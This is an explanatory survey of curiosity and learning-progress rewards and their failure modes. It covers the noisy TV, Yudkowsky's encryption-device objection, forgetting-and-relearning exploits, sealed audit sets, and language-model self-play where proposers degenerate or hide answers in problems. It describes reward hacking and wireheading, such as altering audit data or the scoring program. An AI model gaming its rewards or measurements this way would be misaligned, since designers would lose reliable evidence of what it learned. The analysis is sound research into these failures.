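When a curious agent also has a task, designers can try to stop the bonus from changing what counts as the best way to do it. Potential-based shaping, which rests on a theorem from 1999, does this by giving every state s a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. For instance, the potential might be higher the closer a state is to the exit of a maze. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets the bonus

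$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. If the last state has a potential of zero, the total depends only on where the agent started. The agent earns something for approaching a high-potential state but pays it back on leaving, so it gains nothing by going round in circles. As *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains, a term that doesn't depend on the agent's actions cannot affect which policies are best.

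Most curiosity bonuses don't have this form, because they depend on everything the agent has seen and on networks that are still training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) gives two ways of converting them. One gives the agent its bonuses as usual during an episode and subtracts them all at the last step. The other, generalized reward matching (GRM), is more flexible and can subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. Both require that later actions don't affect a bonus the agent has already received.

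The later penalty must make up for discounting to cancel the bonus exactly. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 takes a penalty of 2.7 if it comes 100 steps later, and about 23,000 if it comes 1,000 steps later. This may be one reason why the methods struggle in long games. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both conversions on Montezuma's Revenge, along with a third method that gradually shrinks the bonus to zero during training. None of the three did better than ordinary random network distillation. The paper also proposed a method that leaves the bonus unchanged unless it would change which action is best for the task, and this method did beat the ordinary bonus. Its guarantee assumes that the agent knows the true value of each action, but in practice the agent only has estimates.

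All these methods keep curiosity from interfering with a task, so they are useful only if there is a task. If the agent's sole purpose is to learn, its task reward is zero everywhere and every policy is equally good. A bonus that kept all policies equally good would give the agent no reason to explore.

### How much does a bonus change behaviour?

Researchers usually judge a curiosity bonus by the agent's score, but two agents can get the same score in very different ways. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, therefore measured where agents went. They used five grid maps from MiniGrid, a set of simple test environments in which the agent sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. The agent gets a reward only for completing the task, and a larger one for finishing quickly. In DoorKey it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In Empty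 it crosses a bare room, in FourRooms it looks for a goal among four connected rooms, and in RedBlueDoors it opens a red door and then a blue one.

The researchers compared agents that had no bonus with agents that had one of three bonuses. The first was based on visit counts, the second on the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues, and the third, called max entropy, rewarded the agent for keeping its choices random. They also trained agents with the GRM version of each bonus. They ran every combination ten times, for about 20 million frames per run.

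To measure the change in behaviour, the researchers ran each trained agent for 5,000 steps on ten versions of a map and recorded the share of time it spent on each square. They then added up the absolute differences between these shares and those of the agent trained without a bonus. A total of 0 means the two agents divided their time among the squares in the same way, and 2 means they had no squares in common. Half of the total is the share of its time that one agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other.

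| Bonus | DoorKey (small) | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Visit counts with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Max entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Max entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curiosity module | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Curiosity module with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

The largest figure, 0.99, means that the max entropy agent would have had to spend about half its time elsewhere. Some of the difference is probably due to chance, since even two agents trained without a bonus would behave differently. But the researchers also drew heatmaps of where the agents went, and some appear to show reward hacking. In FourRooms, the agents with the max entropy and curiosity bonuses spent too long looking around inside rooms, and nearly every kind of bonus lowered the average task reward.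 In RedBlueDoors, the max entropy agent went to the red door and then appeared to ignore the blue one.

In other cases the bonus improved the agent's behaviour. Without a bonus, two of ten runs failed on the small DoorKey map and two of ten failed on RedBlueDoors. With the visit-count bonus, all ten runs succeeded on RedBlueDoors, and the agents took a better route than agents without a bonus. On a larger DoorKey map, only agents with the visit-count bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs. A high figure in the table therefore shows that the bonus changed the agent's behaviour, but not whether the change was bad.

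The results for GRM were mixed. It brought behaviour closer to that of the agents without a bonus in only 5 of the 12 comparisons. It raised the number of successful visit-count runs from four to six on the large DoorKey map, but lowered it from ten to seven on RedBlueDoors. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the best possible policy and doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it in 20 million frames. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues judged from the heatmaps that GRM often made the final behaviour more sensible, even where the measured difference from the agents without a bonus grew. However, they judged this by eye, and heatmaps don't show the order of an agent's actions.

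### Curiosity that ignores noise

Recent methods have made much more progress against the noisy TV. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares several rewards in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts at the edge of the random half and takes 35,000 steps. The researchers then measure how well its model predicts the fixed patterns. A model that has learned nothing and guesses one half for every pixel has an error of 7.07.

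| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned nothing about the learnable half. Random network distillation did almost as badly when it worked from the pixels. It had escaped the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge because it doesn't have to predict what comes next, but 200 random pixels almost never repeat, so every pattern looks new. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found a milder version of this problem. In a maze with a noisy room, an agent using random network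 distillation spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained only to reach a goal. The noise lowered its success rate by 11%, and the other agent's by 8%.

Rewarding an agent for learning progress at each step worked less well than moving at random, although in theory noise should not affect this reward. Each reward depended on a single observation, and one noisy observation is weak evidence of whether the model has improved. Random movement was also a strong baseline because the grid had no obstacles, so an agent could easily reach the learnable half by chance.

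Curiosity-Critic trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much prediction error will remain in each place once the agent's model has finished learning. The reward is the current error minus this estimate. If the estimate is too low somewhere, the agent keeps returning, and the extra visits correct it. An estimate that is too high may last longer, because it lowers the agent's reward for collecting the data that would correct it. The critic can't distinguish true randomness from a pattern that is too difficult for the current model. Bhaskara and Wang see this as an efficient use of a limited model, but it means that an agent might avoid a hard subject because the critic treats it as noise.

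The learning progress method of Hou and colleagues also averages out noise with a second network, and they tested it in more varied settings. In one, a simulated car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They gave the agent an extra action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. Adding this action cut the share of possible situations covered by an agent using the prediction-error bonus of Pathak and colleagues from 91% to 13%. The features behind that bonus are meant to filter out anything that doesn't help identify the agent's own action, but the noise appeared only after one action, so it probably passed through the filter. Random network distillation fell from 46% to 28%, and the noise-subtracting method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues from 33% to 13%. Learning progress fell only from 77% to 67%, though four other methods did better than it without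 noise, each covering more than 80%.

In a three-dimensional maze, the learning progress agent reached more positions than any other agent, whether the noise was a wall of random pixels or a random photograph that appeared when the agent took an idle action. On Atari games with the same kind of idle action, the same agent lost 3.9% of its score in Space Invaders, while the method that had scored highest without noise lost its entire score.

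These methods have therefore removed most of the noisy TV's attraction, at least in small worlds. Bhaskara and Wang have so far tested theirs only in the grid. The other failures mostly remain. Learning progress runs out in familiar places just as novelty does, so an agent can still become detached from an unexplored area. Rewarding learning progress may stop agents from dancing with the skulls, since an agent that has fully learned how a skull moves makes no further progress, but none of these experiments tested that. Filtering out noise also does not help an agent choose between things it can learn. A Pong player might still prefer long rallies to points if it could learn more from the rallies.

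### Which kind of Goodhart failure?

The noisy TV is mainly a case of regressional Goodhart. Prediction error includes both error the agent could reduce by learning and error from noise that nobody could predict. Learning shrinks only the first part, so an agent that keeps seeking high error eventually selects for noise alone. When the agent controls the noise, as with the television in the maze or the button that froze the car, the failure is also causal Goodhart, because pressing the button raises the measure without teaching the agent anything.

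Dancing with skulls fits extremal Goodhart. Early in training, a rare sight usually means that the agent has reached a new part of the game. After it has seen everything within easy reach, the rarest sights left come from situations that are hard to survive. Similarly, learning to return the ball in Pong brings both novelty and points at first, but beyond a certain skill level, longer rallies bring only novelty.

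None of these experiments is a clear example of adversarial Goodhart, because no other party was trying to influence the reward. Even in two-player Pong, the same agent controlled both sides.

Detachment, derailment and a novelty detector that classifies everything as familiar don't fit any of the four variants of Goodhart's law. Under Goodhart's law, the measure rises while performance on the goal gets worse, but an agent that can't find its way back to a maze it has only partly explored also earns less curiosity reward. Go-Explore dealt with this by giving the agent a better memory, and the agent still looks for rarely visited states, like earlier agents.

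## Can a learner collect reward for progress it has not made?

Rewarding an agent for improvement instead of surprise removes most of its incentive to seek out pure noise. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) imagines an agent among red boxes, which hold new patterns that are easy to learn, and blue boxes, which hold white noise. If the agent is rewarded for progress, it can keep earning reward just by opening red boxes.

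In this picture, someone else has filled the boxes. An agent that can act on its surroundings might fill red boxes itself with patterns whose only use is to be learned. It might also forget a pattern and open the same box again. Either way, it would keep earning reward without learning anything its designers care about.

### The encryption device

Schmidhuber presented his theory on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. In *Unforeseen maximum*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that Schmidhuber also proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI. The New Atlantis's live report of the talk (2009) does not mention the moral claim, so that claim rests on Yudkowsky's account.

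Yudkowsky objected during the questions after the talk. He suggested that an agent with this goal would build a device that picks a random cryptographic key, uses it to encrypt a very regular stream of data, and then shows the agent the key.

Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a 128-bit key. Without the key, the stream looks random, so the agent's compressor needs about a million bits to store it. Once the key arrives, the compressor can replace the stream with the key, the number of ones (about 20 bits) and a program that repeats the encryption. If that program takes 10,000 bits, the description shrinks to about 10,150 bits and the agent earns about 990,000 bits of reward. The compressor can then reuse the program, so the agent earns about 999,850 bits when it receives the key to another million encrypted ones. The learnable pattern in the earlier two-screen example was worth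 about 15 bits.

The key has to come from outside the agent, because Schmidhuber wants the agent to store its entire history, including its own actions. If the agent chose the key, the key would already be in that history. Yudkowsky's device avoids this problem by generating the key internally.

The agent can repeat the trick for as long as it likes because of the way these rewards add up. Let $h_t$ be the agent's history up to step t, $p_t$ its compressor at that point, and $C(p,h)$ the number of bits that compressor p needs for history h. The reward at step t is $C(p_{t-1},h_t) - C(p_t,h_t)$, and rearranging the sum of these rewards over T steps gives

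$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[C(p_{t-1},h_t)-C(p_{t-1},h_{t-1})\big] + C(p_0,h_0) - C(p_T,h_T)$$

The sum on the right adds up the bits each new observation takes up when it arrives. Apart from the small starting term $C(p_0,h_0)$, the total reward is therefore this sum minus the number of bits the whole history takes up at the end. The agent earns the most from data that looks random when it arrives and later turns out to be simple. A compressor that can always store data unchanged never needs more than about one bit for each zero or one, so no source can yield more than about one bit of reward per bit observed. After the first round, the encryption device comes within a fraction of a percent of that limit.

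Science does worse by this measure because a good theory lets the agent encode later observations in few bits as soon as they arrive, which leaves less to save. Under the formula, an agent can also earn more by learning later. If every symbol of a pattern takes one bit to encode until the agent finds the rule, an agent that finds it after 10 symbols saves about 10 bits, while one that waits for 1,000 symbols saves about 1,000. Discounting later rewards would weaken this incentive, but an agent that can influence when its compressor learns might still gain by waiting.

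### What the objection shows

Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate a general mistake. A designer compares the options that come to mind, finds that doing science scores highest, and concludes that an agent with this reward will do science. But the agent has more options, including one that scores higher and has much less value. In the terms introduced earlier, the proxy is hackable, and the designer has missed the policy that hacks it. Yudkowsky suspects that people miss options like the encryption device, which is neither normal nor good, because they search for plans that are both.

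He adds in a 2016 talk, published as *AI Alignment* by the AI safety group MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), that the problem may not show up during testing. An agent that can't yet build the device may do useful science, and its designers may take this as evidence that the reward is sound. He also doubts that penalising the bad option would fix the problem, because a more capable agent would look for the nearest alternative that the penalty doesn't cover.

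The objection is a strong thought experiment. Its arithmetic is easy to check, and any agent that can write and run programs could build the device in a few lines of code. The objection shows that the behavior that maximizes compression progress is very different from science, but not that an agent in training would find the device, or that a small amount of this reward would do harm alongside other goals. An agent rewarded for compression progress may explore very well in a maze where it has nothing to encrypt.

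The agent's progress is also real in the narrow sense, since it has learned the key and its description of its history becomes shorter. What it has learned is true but almost worthless, so the objection concerns the "worth knowing" part of the target.

### Random seeds and the cost of computing

Even if a designer banned encryption, a learner could use a device similar to Yudkowsky's. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes one and credits the idea to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program that stretches a random starting value, the seed, into a longer sequence that looks random. Suppose it turns a seed of n bits into 2n bits. A learner with limited computing power has to store all 2n bits until it reads the seed. It can then store the seed and the generator instead, which saves about n bits, and the learner can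 make n as large as it likes.

Whether this earns reward depends on how the agent penalizes computing time. If there is no penalty, the reward disappears. Before it sees the seed, the learner can store the first n bits or so of the sequence along with a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces them. This description takes about n bits, so learning the seed doesn't shorten it.

Schmidhuber also offers a measure that adds one bit for every doubling of the running time. According to Looks, the seed would save only about log n bits under such a measure, but that figure appears to be too low. Trying all $2^n$ seeds adds about n bits for running time, and the program must also store the n bits it checks the seeds against. The total is about 2n bits, no better than storing the sequence unchanged, so the seed still saves about n bits.

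The same penalty does limit Yudkowsky's device. A program that tries every 128-bit key adds about 128 bits for running time and another 128 for the stretch of stream it has to match. Before the key arrives, the million encrypted bits therefore count as only about 256 bits, plus the length of the program. The key then saves about 128 bits instead of almost a million. However, the agent could encrypt 256 bits at a time and still get about half a bit of reward per bit observed.

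In practice, the agent would probably earn the full reward. Looks points out that compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power, which can't search through every seed. Their compressors will keep storing the sequence bit by bit until the seed arrives.

Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that a learner is rewarded for progress on books or pictures of faces but not on a pseudorandom sequence. He offers this mainly as a better account of human curiosity, since people care about faces and relationships far more than about arbitrary data. To build a machine this way, someone would have to decide in advance which data matters. The weights would then become part of the proxy, and the agent would have a reason to look for worthless data that gets a high weight.

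### Has Schmidhuber replied?

Schmidhuber does not appear to have answered the objection in print, although he knew of at least Rayhawk's version, since Looks thanks him for discussing the paper. He comes closest to a defence in his 2008 paper, where he writes that many systems exist to solve problems set from outside and that curiosity helps them when outside rewards are rare. An agent that also had to earn outside rewards would lose something by spending all its time on encrypted ones. This defends compression progress only as an aid to other goals.

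Herrmann and Schmidhuber's recent work leaves the problem open, since they discuss the noisy TV but not encryption. They consider a new observation most interesting when it allows a shorter description of what the system has already stored, and a decryption key does exactly this. They also treat recent progress as the best sign of more to come, so the encryption device would nearly always look promising.

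The paper considers the worry that its measure ignores content. It responds that an experienced agent will learn what to expect from different kinds of data, for instance that a mathematical proof will reward long study while a noisy recording won't. These expectations would help the agent predict which subjects will yield progress, but they wouldn't steer it away from the device, because an agent that understood the device would correctly predict a large reward from using it.

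### Forgetting, relearning and easy data

An agent can also collect reward for progress by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing. This works if it earns reward whenever its predictions improve and loses nothing when they get worse. If its loss rises from 1 bit to 1.5 and then falls back to 1, it earns 0.5 bits of reward. After 1,000 such cycles it has earned 500 bits, but its predictions are no better than at the start.

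Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, call this kind of reward "clipped" because it replaces every negative amount with zero. The remedy is to keep the sign, so that the agent loses 0.5 when it forgets and regains 0.5 when it relearns. The sign is easy to leave out by accident. Schmidhuber's simplest formula for his reward, old length minus new length, is negative when the length increases. But he also describes the reward in words as something the agent gets whenever its compressor saves bits, which could suggest that only gains count.

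Keeping the sign doesn't help if the agent chooses the data that measures its progress. A student who writes their own weekly tests can pick a new, easy topic each time, improve on every one, and forget most of the mathematics they were supposed to learn. Mittal and Gupta give a minimal example, a model with two adjustable numbers. The designers care only about predictions that depend on the first number, but predictions on the agent's own data depend only on the second. If the agent improves the second number and lets the first get worse, it earns reward at every step while the predictions the designers care about get worse.

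Schmidhuber's rule that the old and new compressors must work on the same history blocks only the crudest ways for an agent to collect reward for progress it has not made, because the agent's actions still determine what goes into that history.

### A fixed test that the learner cannot touch

Mittal and Gupta propose measuring progress on data that is independent of the learner's choices. The learner may train on any data, but its reward depends on its progress on an audit set, which is test data that the designers fix in advance. The set is sealed, meaning the learner can't select, alter or inspect the data and sees only the scores that the designers release.

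Let $\theta_t$ be the learner's model after step t, and let $E(\theta)$ be the average surprise of model θ on audit data, called the audit loss. For now, suppose that the designers can measure this average exactly. The reward is the signed fall in the loss:

$$r_t = E(\theta_{t-1}) - E(\theta_t)$$

Over T steps, every loss between the first and the last cancels out, just as the potentials did in potential-based shaping:

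$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = E(\theta_0) - E(\theta_T)$$

The total reward equals the learner's improvement from start to finish, so forgetting and relearning cancel out. The encryption device gets no reward unless the audit set contains its output. Since the loss can't fall below some minimum, the total reward is also limited, so the learner can't keep collecting reward while its audit performance stands still.

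These rewards favour some policies over others because the final loss depends on what the learner has learned, whereas the shaping bonuses did not change which policy was best.

The formula for compression progress had an extra term because new observations kept adding to the description. An audit set receives no new observations, so its formula doesn't need that term.

This result applies to an undiscounted sum of rewards. If the learner discounts later rewards, it can gain from temporary improvements. With a discount factor of 0.99, an improvement worth 1 that disappears 100 steps later still gives the learner a net reward of about 0.63. A designer who wants lasting knowledge would have to keep the discount factor close to 1.

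### How much can a finite test set overpay?

Real audit sets are finite, so they give only an estimate of the loss. Let $\hat E(\theta)$ be the average loss on the n examples in the set, and $E(\theta)$ the average loss on all the data the designers drew those examples from. Let Δ be the largest gap between the two for any model the learner could reach. Mittal and Gupta show that the learner's total reward can exceed its true improvement by at most 2Δ.

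The proof takes one line. The rewards still cancel, so only the first and last models matter. At worst, the audit set makes the first model look worse than it is by Δ and the last model look better by Δ:

$$\hat E(\theta_0) - \hat E(\theta_T) \le [E(\theta_0)+\Delta] - [E(\theta_T)-\Delta] = E(\theta_0)-E(\theta_T)+2\Delta$$

The bound on false reward doesn't depend on the number of training steps. It is the same after a million steps as after ten, provided that Δ covers every model the learner can reach.

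The difficulty is in keeping Δ small. If the learner can reach only N models and every loss lies between 0 and R, a standard result from statistics gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\Delta \le R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Mittal and Gupta cap the loss at about 4.6 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) by treating any probability below 1% that a model gives the right answer as 1%. With 1,000 possible models and 512 audit examples, the bound on Δ at 95% confidence is about 0.47 nats, so the learner could collect up to 0.94 nats of false reward. Four times as many audit examples would halve both figures.

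This simple version of the bound is useless even for a small neural network. A network with 50 weights of 32 bits each has $2^{1600}$ possible settings, so with 512 examples the formula gives a Δ of about 4.8, which is more than the largest possible loss. Real training probably reaches far fewer models than that, and statisticians have finer ways of counting them. But finer counting can't make Δ small for a network that can memorise the audit set, because its Δ really is large.

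### Why noise stops paying

The same argument limits what a learner can earn from randomness. Suppose that part of the audit set consists of tosses of a fair coin. A model's average surprise on any data is the entropy of the data (the randomness that no model can remove) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. This divergence is never negative, so the loss can't fall below the entropy, and the total reward is at most

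$$E(\theta_0) - H$$

where H is the entropy. If the learner starts out believing that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, its average surprise is about 1.74 bits. The entropy of a fair coin is 1 bit, so the coin can pay the learner 0.74 bits in total for correcting its mistake. After that it pays nothing, however long the learner watches.

Mittal and Gupta used Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, to check this result, the cancellation of rewards and the step from Δ to 2Δ. The mathematics is simple, and any doubts are about whether a real system meets the conditions.

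### Tests on grid puzzles

Mittal and Gupta tested whether audited progress can also usefully guide learning. They trained models on puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. A generator produced fresh examples from 24 puzzle families with learnable rules. Another 8 families contained only random noise.

A separate program, the scheduler, chose which family to practise next. It gave each family a weight that grew when practice on that family earned reward, and it occasionally picked families at random to avoid missing anything. Among the learners that used this scheduler, only the reward differed. For comparison, the researchers included learners that chose families uniformly at random or in a fixed rotation, and an "oracle" that knew which families were learnable. They trained each learner for 5,000 steps with each of 20 random seeds.

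| Reward or rule | Share of training spent on noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 50.4% | 0.338 |
| Curiosity module | 17.9% | 0.347 |
| Random network distillation | 25.1% | 0.371 |
| Fixed rotation | 25.0% | 0.371 |
| Uniform choice | 25.0% | 0.376 |
| Audited progress | 21.9% | 0.387 |
| Oracle | 0% | 0.391 |

The learner rewarded for prediction error spent half its training on noise, as the noisy TV problem predicts. Audited progress came closest to the oracle and beat prediction error in all 20 runs, but it was only slightly better than choosing at random. It cut the share of training spent on noise from 25% to 21.9% and raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Even the oracle, which spent no training on noise, gained only 1.5 points over random choice, so this experiment left little room for any reward to improve on random choice.

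Mittal and Gupta say that the lead in accuracy is narrow and that the clearer difference is in how much training went to noise. But the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues spent even less on noise and still did worse than random choice. Avoiding noise was evidently not enough, and audited progress may have done better by choosing well among the learnable puzzles. The comparison also somewhat favours audited progress, because the researchers measured accuracy on a sealed audit set and only this learner's reward came from such a set.

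### What happens without each safeguard

The other tests each removed one condition, and their results were much larger. In the test of forgetting and relearning, the learner became slightly worse, with a true change of −0.072, but received an average reward of 1.417 when the reward counted only gains. The signed reward was exactly −0.072, as the theorem requires.

When the researchers scored progress on the learner's own training data, the learner earned a reward of between 29 and 30, while progress on the audit set was only 0.72 to 0.74. The reward overstated the improvement by a factor of about 40. This happened even at the setting where the learner's data differed least from the audit data, so a preference for easy data probably isn't the main reason. More likely, each update improves predictions on the examples the learner has just seen, and the next update undoes part of that improvement.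 The reward counts every gain, whether or not it lasts. At the setting where the data differed most, performance on the audit set fell slightly.

Audit sets also became unreliable when the learner could exploit them. A learner that trained directly on 24 audit examples appeared to improve by 2.39 while its performance on fresh data got worse by 1.50. Even a learner that saw only its scores on a reused audit set inflated its measured progress beyond the 2Δ threshold in all 20 runs. Standard precautions, such as rounding the scores, prevented this.

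In another test, Mittal and Gupta rescaled their model's probabilities without changing which answer had the highest probability. This changed the model's audit loss but not its accuracy. For example, a forecaster that is always 99% confident but right only 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions would have an average surprise of about 1.34 bits. Lowering its confidence to 80% would reduce this to 0.72 bits and earn it 0.62 bits of reward, without any more correct answers. More accurate confidence is a real improvement, but it might disappoint designers who expected new discoveries.

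### Who chooses the test?

Mittal and Gupta call their result "a measurement condition, not a safety guarantee". The result assumes that the learner can't alter the audit set and can't reach so many models that it could memorise the set. These conditions are harder to meet with more capable learners. A system with access to its own training code might find the audit data or change the program that computes the score, which would be wireheading. The audit data and the scoring program therefore have to be inaccessible to the learner, a requirement that is also relevant to whether a system's parts should score themselves.

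Even a perfectly sealed audit set rewards only the knowledge it tests. If the set contained only grid puzzles, a learner would earn nothing for discovering a new law of chemistry. A learner also has no reason to preserve knowledge that the set doesn't test. Mittal and Gupta say their theorems don't certify that the audit data captures everything its designers care about, and they warn that high audited progress could give people false assurance. If the audit set consisted of encrypted streams, a learner could earn its reward legitimately by working out how to decrypt them, without learning anything of value.

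A fixed audit set also stops providing reward once the learner reaches the lowest possible loss on it, however much remains to be discovered. The designers could replace the set with a new one, and the total reward would then be the sum of the improvements on each. But each new set brings data that the learner can't yet predict, like the new observations that made the encryption device a source of reward. If the learner could influence the choice of the next set, it could request one that looks random but becomes simple once the learner has the key.

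## What goes wrong when language models are rewarded for posing learnable problems?

Good human-written problems are scarce and expensive, so some developers now have one language model invent problems for another to practise on.

### Proposer and solver

In a method researchers call self-play, a proposer model writes problems and a solver model attempts them. The two are often copies of the same model, or a single model given two different prompts.

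Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues describe a simple version in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025). The only human input is a prompt that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. In each round, the proposer writes a problem and the solver answers it four times. Nobody supplies the correct answer, so the most common answer counts as correct, and each attempt that matches it gets a reward of 1. The proposer gets 1 if the attempts partly agree. It gets nothing if they all agree, which suggests the problem is too easy, or if they all differ, which suggests it is too hard. Training then makes the rewarded outputs more likely.

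The proposer's problems got harder, going from 563 + 247 − 189 at the start to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 by step 20. A model with 3 billion parameters improved from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Most of this gain did not depend on the proposer's reward, because the solver still reached 93% and 56% when the researchers left the proposer untrained.

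The harder sum also shows the weakness of majority voting. The solver rounded 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and answered 235, but the correct answer is about 235.7. If most attempts contain the same mistake, majority voting rewards the wrong answer.

Other systems mark answers more reliably. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the problems are about short computer programs, and the system runs each program to find the correct answer.

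### Why middling problems pay the most

Rewarding the proposer for a high pass rate, the share of the solver's attempts at a problem that succeed, encourages it to make problems too easy. In *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), a model that earned reward when it could solve its own rewritten problems could put hints, or even the answer, into them. If the reward is for a low pass rate instead, the proposer may pose problems that are too hard. *No Regrets* (2024) reports that in simulated navigation tasks, scoring levels by failure alone works poorly because it favours levels that nobody can solve.

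The usual compromise is a reward that peaks somewhere in between. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) defines a problem's learnability as

$$p(1-p)$$

This formula comes from the way developers train the solver. Common training methods compare each attempt's score with the average score on the same problem. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Otherwise, a success scores 1 − p above the average and a failure scores p below it. The average squared difference is

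$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

which is largest, at 0.25, when the solver succeeds half the time.

Experiments give mixed support for aiming at a 50% pass rate. *SPICE* (2025) compared four rewards for the proposer, and one that peaks at a 50% pass rate gave the best results. But when Chae, Alam and Rastogi put a similar reward into Absolute Zero (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025), final accuracy fell by 2%. Absolute Zero's own reward is 1 minus the pass rate, as long as at least one attempt succeeds, so it favours harder problems.

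All these rewards depend on how hard a problem is for the solver now. None of them depends on whether practice makes it easier.

### A coin toss that pays for ever

Suppose a problem asks for the result of a coin toss, and the marking program tosses a new coin for each attempt. The solver is right half the time whatever it answers, so the pass rate stays at 0.5 and the proposer earns the maximum reward, 0.25, in every round.

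Now take a real problem that the solver also gets right half the time at first, and suppose each round of practice halves its failure rate. The proposer earns 0.25 in the first round, then 0.19, 0.11 and 0.06. However long this continues, the total never exceeds

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k}\,(1-2^{-k}) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The coin problem is a version of the noisy TV problem, except that the proposer can write as many noisy problems as it likes. Absolute Zero's reward has the same flaw, but it is highest for a different noisy problem. If the solver makes eight attempts, 1 − p gives the highest average reward, about 0.65 per round, when the answer is a random choice among four options.

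If the marking program tosses the coin only once and stores the result, the proposer's reward also depends on how the solver answers. A solver that guesses heads and tails equally often still passes half the time. One that always answers "heads" passes either every time or never, so the proposer gets no reward. To keep getting rewarded, the proposer has to find questions on which the solver's answers vary.

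*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how fast a model learns when the marking is sometimes wrong. The speed is proportional to

$$J = 1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}$$

where $\delta_{FN}$ is the share of right answers marked wrong and $\delta_{FP}$ the share of wrong answers marked right. For the coin, both are one half, so J is zero. The solver learns nothing from the problem that pays the proposer the most.

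R-Zero is a system that rewards its proposer most when half of the solver's answers agree. The solver's answers may disagree because a problem is hard or because it has no right answer, for instance when it leaves out a necessary condition. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check 200 of R-Zero's problems from each round. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero trains its solver only on problems with middling agreement, and among the fifth-round problems that passed this filter, an even smaller share, 27.6%, were valid.

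To test whether the invalid problems did harm, the researchers trained one model on 1,273 of R-Zero's problems and another on the same set with its 507 invalid problems repaired. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.5% for the other. Over ten rounds of self-play, R-Zero's average rose from 46.2% to 49.1% and then fell to 34.6%.

Li and colleagues then trained the solver to reject invalid problems and penalised the proposer for writing them. They also withheld reward for problems that repeated others in the same batch. With these changes, the average was still at its highest, 51.9%, in the tenth round. The solver first had to learn to recognise invalid problems, using examples that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled.

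### The either-or theorems

Formal mathematics should be much safer, because the proof checker Lean accepts only correct proofs, so a solver can't pass by guessing. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an unusually long run of about 200 rounds of self-play, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 3,323 formal problems. In each round, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem for each problem the solver had not yet solved. The solver attempted every original and invented problem eight times. The proposer's reward for difficulty was 1 − p, but the proposer earned nothing for theorems that the solver never proved or that were among the easiest 30% of the round.

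With this reward alone, the proposer's output degenerated after about 4 million attempts by the solver. More than 80% of its theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems. The conclusions of its theorems also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. To prove such a theorem, the solver needs to prove only one of the alternatives. Adding alternatives was probably an easy way to make a theorem provable but hard to prove.

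The proposer was now producing far more theorems that the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer of the original problems than in a run that prevented this collapse. This is an example of extremal Goodhart, because theorems of the right difficulty were usually useful practice early in training but no longer were under heavier optimisation.

The remedy was a judge, which Bailey and colleagues call the Guide. It is a copy of the original model that does not change during self-play. It rates each invented theorem's relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and its redundancy as 1 if it has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. The score is

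$$\text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})$$

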